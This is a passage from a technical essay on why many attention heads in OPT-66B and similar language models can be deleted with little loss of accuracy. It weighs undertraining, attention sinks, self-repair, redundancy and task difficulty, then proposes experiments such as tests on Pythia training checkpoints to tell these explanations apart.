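|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 180 or 300 billion | 2.7 or 4.5 | 30% |
| OPT-30B | 180 or 300 billion | 6 or 10 | 40% |
| OPT-6.7B | 180 or 300 billion | 27 or 45 | 50% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 trillion | 154 | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 286 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 15 trillion | about 214 | 62.5% of head groups |

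OPT-66B was trained on less than a quarter of the tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla paper recommends. A smaller model trained on more text would have been a better use of the same computing power, but this does not show that any particular head lacked a function.

OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B are about the same size, and each has 1,024 heads. Llama 2 7B was trained on 286 tokens per parameter, between 6 and 11 times as many as OPT-6.7B, yet both models needed only half of their heads. Llama 2 7B lost more accuracy when the other half were removed, but much of the difference comes from MMLU, on which OPT-6.7B was already scoring close to chance. On the other eight tasks, the average losses were 0.6 and 0.8 points. Too little training therefore cannot be the whole explanation for why so many heads could be removed.

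A weaker version of the argument fits the table better. Training might make a large difference below some ratio of tokens to parameters and little difference above it, which would explain why only the two largest OPT models needed less than half of their heads. But all OPT models were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter. The drop from 50% to 30% of heads needed could therefore come from size alone.

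Llama 3.1 has the same problem. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compared models in this family, from 8 billion parameters and 1,024 heads to 405 billion parameters and 16,128 heads. The smallest model's heads were much more active, judged by how weakly they focused on the first token. The paper uses this family because its models had very similar training. However, each model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the smallest had about 1,900 tokens per parameter and the largest fewer than 40.

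Separating the effect of size from that of training requires comparing models of the same size trained for different lengths of time. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, using models of about 60 million parameters, but they counted sink heads instead of deleting heads. Sink heads appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps and became more common over the rest of the 20,000 steps. When the models were trained on much less text for the same number of steps, sink heads disappeared. If sink heads are idle, more training produced more idle heads in these models, which is the opposite of what the undertraining argument implies. However, the models were about a thousandth the size of OPT-66B.

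*Small LLMs* (2026) describes a larger comparison between a model with the Llama-3.1-8B design trained on 200 billion tokens, or 25 per parameter, and Meta's own version, trained on far more. Both models receive further training after pruning, so the comparison measures how well they recover rather than how many heads they could lose without it.

Later training on instructions and human preferences does not consistently reduce the number of idle heads either. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove 8% of the heads from the base version of OLMo 2 7B on MMLU, but 19% to 21% from its three further-trained versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell from 17% in the base version to 11% in the instruction-tuned one.

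### Heads with nothing to find

At every position, a head's attention weights must add up to 1, even if the text contains nothing relevant to that head. Suppose a head responds to opening brackets and the text has none. It might give three tokens a score of −5 each. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so each token still receives a third of the attention, and the head adds an average of three irrelevant values to the hidden state.

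A token with a high score and a very small value vector prevents this. If the first token in the text scores 0 and the three others score −5, the first token's weight is

$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + 3e^{-5}} \approx 0.98$$

Suppose a head gives 98% of its attention to the first token, whose value has length 0.1, and the other 2% to tokens whose values have length 10. The head's output then has a length of at most $0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 10 \approx 0.3$, whereas without the first token it could be as long as 10, so attending to the first token in effect switches the head off.

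Gu and colleagues found this arrangement in Llama 3 8B. The first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key vectors are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, so the first token gets high attention scores.

To measure how common this is, they counted a head as a sink head if its sink score (its average attention to the first token) exceeded a threshold $\epsilon$, usually 0.3. For a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the share of sink heads is

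$$\mathrm{Sink}^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\left(S^{(\ell,h)} > \epsilon\right)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The researchers then tested whether sinks arise because attention weights must add up to 1. With ordinary softmax, 18.2% of the heads in their 60-million-parameter models were sink heads. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid, which weights each token independently, reduced this share to 0.4% and slightly improved the loss. Rescaling the sigmoid weights to add up to 1 raised it to 30.2%. In models with 1 billion parameters, the sigmoid reduced the share from 45.1% to 2.5%, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

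They also gave each head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero, and the sinks moved entirely from the first token to this key. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a similar learned outlet absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads, but that the first token remained the main sink in others.

These experiments explain where a head's attention goes when no token is relevant to it, but not why no token is relevant. A head with sigmoid attention can also be idle, by giving every token a weight near zero. Sok and colleagues point out that no one has tested whether giving a model an explicit outlet for unused attention eliminates the redundancy or only moves it to the outlet.

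The share of sink heads also depends on training settings other than the amount of text. Gu and colleagues varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of sink heads from 18% to 41%, while the loss rose only from 3.73 to 3.80.

### Whether sink heads are the removable heads

Sok and colleagues deleted one head at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured accuracy on MMLU. Deleting a head with a high sink score consistently left accuracy close to the intact model's. Deleting a low-scoring head had more varied effects and occasionally lowered accuracy. This pattern was clearest in Gemma-3-4B, which has 272 heads, while the Llama model has 1,024 and the Qwen model has 1,152. The researchers suggest that each head contributes more in a model with fewer heads.

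High sink scores were most common in the later layers. They were a less reliable sign of redundancy in early layers, because deleting heads from high-scoring early layers of Llama-3.1-8B sometimes lowered accuracy. Sok and colleagues propose that later layers need fewer heads because the hidden state has mostly stopped changing by then, but they do not test this explanation directly.

A sink head is not necessarily removable. With the threshold of 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens, Gu and colleagues counted 92% of the heads in Llama 2 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B as sink heads, but neither model could lose nearly that many. A head that puts 30% of its attention on the first token still puts the other 70% on the rest of the text.

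Not every idle head focuses on the first token. Averaged over 14 models, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove only 4.6% of heads on MMLU when they chose them by first-token attention, compared with 12.2% when they used the best of their other scores. The gap was largest in the OLMo 2 models, with shares of 1.5% and 19.5% in the instruction-tuned version. OLMo 2 models also use another sink token later in the text, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token instead of the first. A head can also have a small output because all the values it averages are small, regardless of which tokens it attends to.

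A head that is idle on one kind of text may also be active on another. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Tianyu Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that one head of Llama 2 7B was idle on Wikipedia text but important for program code. If OPT-66B has similar heads, deleting them could damage its ability to write code without lowering its accuracy on the 14 tasks.

The evidence about sinks in OPT-66B is indirect. Gu and colleagues found stronger sinks in OPT models than in Pythia models of similar size, but they compared whole models and did not check whether the removable heads were sink heads. Shrestha and colleagues measured a small rise in perplexity with 30% of OPT-66B's heads active, which suggests that most heads add little to any one prediction. This supports the idea of idle heads but does not show that the same heads are idle every time.

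The sink explanation only partly fits where OPT-66B's removable heads are. The model's important heads cluster in the intermediate layers, so many of the removable ones must be in early or late layers. Gu and colleagues found that sinks were weaker in the early layers of the models they examined. Sinks could therefore account for many of the removable heads in OPT-66B's late layers, but probably for fewer of those in its early layers.

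### Compensation by other components

A head can also do useful work and still be removable, if other components take over when it is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, call this self-repair and illustrate it with a small model. An input $u$ passes through a component $x$, so that normally $x = u$. A later component $f$ adds to the output:

$$y = x + f(x,u), \qquad f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

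In the intact model, $x$ contributes $u$ and $f$ contributes 0, so the output is $u + 0 = u$. If researchers delete $x$ by setting it to zero, $f$ contributes $u$ instead, and the output is $0 + u = u$. The measured effect of deleting $x$ is therefore zero, even though $x$ produced the entire output in the intact model.

The paper contrasts this with erasure, where $f(x,u) = -x$. The later component always cancels $x$, so the output is zero whether or not $x$ is deleted. Deletion has no effect in either case, but under erasure this is because $x$ never contributed to the output. A deletion test therefore cannot distinguish the two. McGrath and colleagues report that both are good models of what they observed in real language models.

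Layer normalisation can compensate for a missing head even without a backup component. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first of which is evidence for the correct answer, and normalisation divides both by the state's length. The state (6, 8) becomes (0.60, 0.80). If deleting a head removes (1, 1), the state is (5, 7), which becomes (0.58, 0.81). Deleting the head therefore reduces the evidence by 17% before normalisation but by only about 3% after it.

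Self-repair can easily hide the importance of a single head, but it is less clear how it could make up for the loss of 70% of heads, because many of the backups would be gone too. If every head had one backup and researchers deleted 70% of heads at random, only 30% of the deleted heads would still have their backup. With five possible backups each, $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, would have at least one left, and with ten, 97% would. Self-repair could therefore explain the result for OPT-66B only if many heads could replace one another.

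However, Bansal and colleagues ranked heads by a gradient score rather than removing them at random, so they may have removed the backup heads themselves. Suppose a backup becomes active only after the main head has lost half of its output. Slightly weakening the main head would then change the loss, so the main head would get a high score. The backup has no output in the intact model, so its score would be zero. The procedure would keep the main head and delete the backup, with no effect on accuracy.

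Some of the 3,225 deleted heads may be backups of this kind. The pruned model would then work normally but be more vulnerable to further damage. Consistent with this, when the prompt included five solved examples, removing 10% of the feed-forward blocks lowered accuracy in the model missing 70% of its heads but not in the one missing 60%.

### Many small contributions

A model may also survive deletions because many components contribute to the same answer, even if none of them responds to the loss of another. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) compares this to an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so information can bypass any one layer. The paper suggests that training therefore creates many short, partly independent routes through the network.

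The researchers deleted a layer, or swapped two neighbouring layers, in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, except when the change involved the first layer or, in some models, the last. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one. Models with more layers were also more robust, which suggests one reason OPT-66B, with 64 layers, might tolerate more damage than smaller models.

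An ensemble can lose many useful members before its accuracy falls. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of 100 heads adds 0.05 to the log-odds of the correct one. The total is 5, so the model gives the correct answer a probability of 99%. Removing 70 heads lowers the total to 1.5 and the probability to 82%. The model still chooses the correct answer, even though all the removed heads were useful.

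If this explanation is right, perplexity should rise well before accuracy falls. Sok and colleagues saw this in Llama-3.1-8B after deleting 12% of the heads, but no one has published the perplexity of OPT-66B with a fixed 70% of its heads deleted. Shrestha and colleagues measured a rise of only 5%, which fits idle heads better, although they could choose different heads for every token.

Training may also encourage redundancy directly. GPT-2 tolerated layer deletion better than Pythia, and Lad and colleagues suspect this is due to dropout, which randomly sets some numbers inside the model to zero during training so that the model cannot depend on any one of them. They also note that a GPT-2 layer has fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less. Zhang and colleagues trained OPT with dropout, which could have made its heads easier to remove regardless of how much text the models were trained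 on. But Pythia's middle layers also tolerated deletion, and Pythia was trained without dropout, so dropout is not essential.

### Tasks that need few heads

The 14 tasks may require few of the abilities that OPT-66B's heads provide. In each task, the model compares given answers, usually after reading a short text. Heads that help with arithmetic, long documents or program code could be useful for other tasks and still be removable in this experiment.

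If this explanation is right, the share of heads that can be removed from the same model should vary by task. Nam and colleagues found that far fewer heads were irrelevant to mathematical problems than to commonsense questions. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had mixed results. They could remove 29% of the heads in Qwen2.5-7B on PIQA but only 8% on MMLU, while in Llama-3.1-8B they could remove 17% or 18% on PIQA, Winogrande and MMLU. These tests also differed in prompt length, since MMLU prompts with five solved examples have around 3,000 tokens and the PIQA prompts had no examples.

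The explanation also predicts that larger models can lose a larger share of their heads, because if a task needs a fixed number of heads, any beyond that number can be removed. The OPT results only partly fit this prediction. OPT-30B and OPT-66B needed about the same number of heads per layer, but the total number needed rose from about 530 in OPT-6.7B to 1,110 in OPT-30B and 1,430 in OPT-66B.

Easy tasks cannot explain every difference between models. Llama 3.1 70B needed a much larger share of its attention heads than OPT-66B on the same nine tests. Part of this gap comes from selecting heads in whole groups, but part may come from differences in accuracy, because a model also needs few heads for a task that is too hard for it. OPT-66B was already close to chance on MMLU, whereas Llama 3.1 70B answered 75% of the questions correctly.

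### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The explanations are compatible because they concern different steps. Too little training could leave heads without a function, and softmax could then cause those heads to attend to the first token. Easy tasks could make useful heads look unnecessary as well. If some of the deleted heads did matter, the rest of the model could compensate for their loss.

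Researchers could test the undertraining argument directly on the Pythia models. EleutherAI trained every size on about 300 billion tokens and published checkpoints, or saved copies, from throughout training. The 2.8-billion-parameter model passed OPT-66B's ratio of 2.7 to 4.5 tokens per parameter after about 8 to 13 billion tokens, and the Chinchilla ratio after 56 billion. Researchers could rank and delete heads in the same way at each checkpoint. A steady fall in the removable share would support the undertraining argument, while a constant or rising share would count against it. Early checkpoints score no better than chance on many questions, so the test would also need to measure loss on ordinary text.

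The same checkpoints could help separate the effect of training from that of model size. The 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 20 tokens per parameter after 28 billion tokens, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model did so after 138 billion. If a larger share of heads could still be removed from the larger model at that ratio, size would matter independently of training.

A different experiment on OPT-66B could distinguish idle heads from self-repair. Researchers would record the outputs of all later components in the intact model, delete a set of heads, and hold the later outputs at their recorded values. If the heads were idle, this would change almost nothing. If later components normally compensate for deleted heads, holding their outputs fixed would prevent that, and accuracy would fall. In the self-repair example, setting $x$ to zero while holding $f$ at its original value of zero changes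 the output from $u$ to 0.

Testing the pruned models on mathematics, code and long written answers would show how much the result depends on the choice of tasks. These tests would be most informative on a model that does well on them before pruning, which rules out OPT-66B for the hardest ones. Comparing the sink scores of the deleted and remaining heads would then show whether the heads that no task needs are mostly sink heads.
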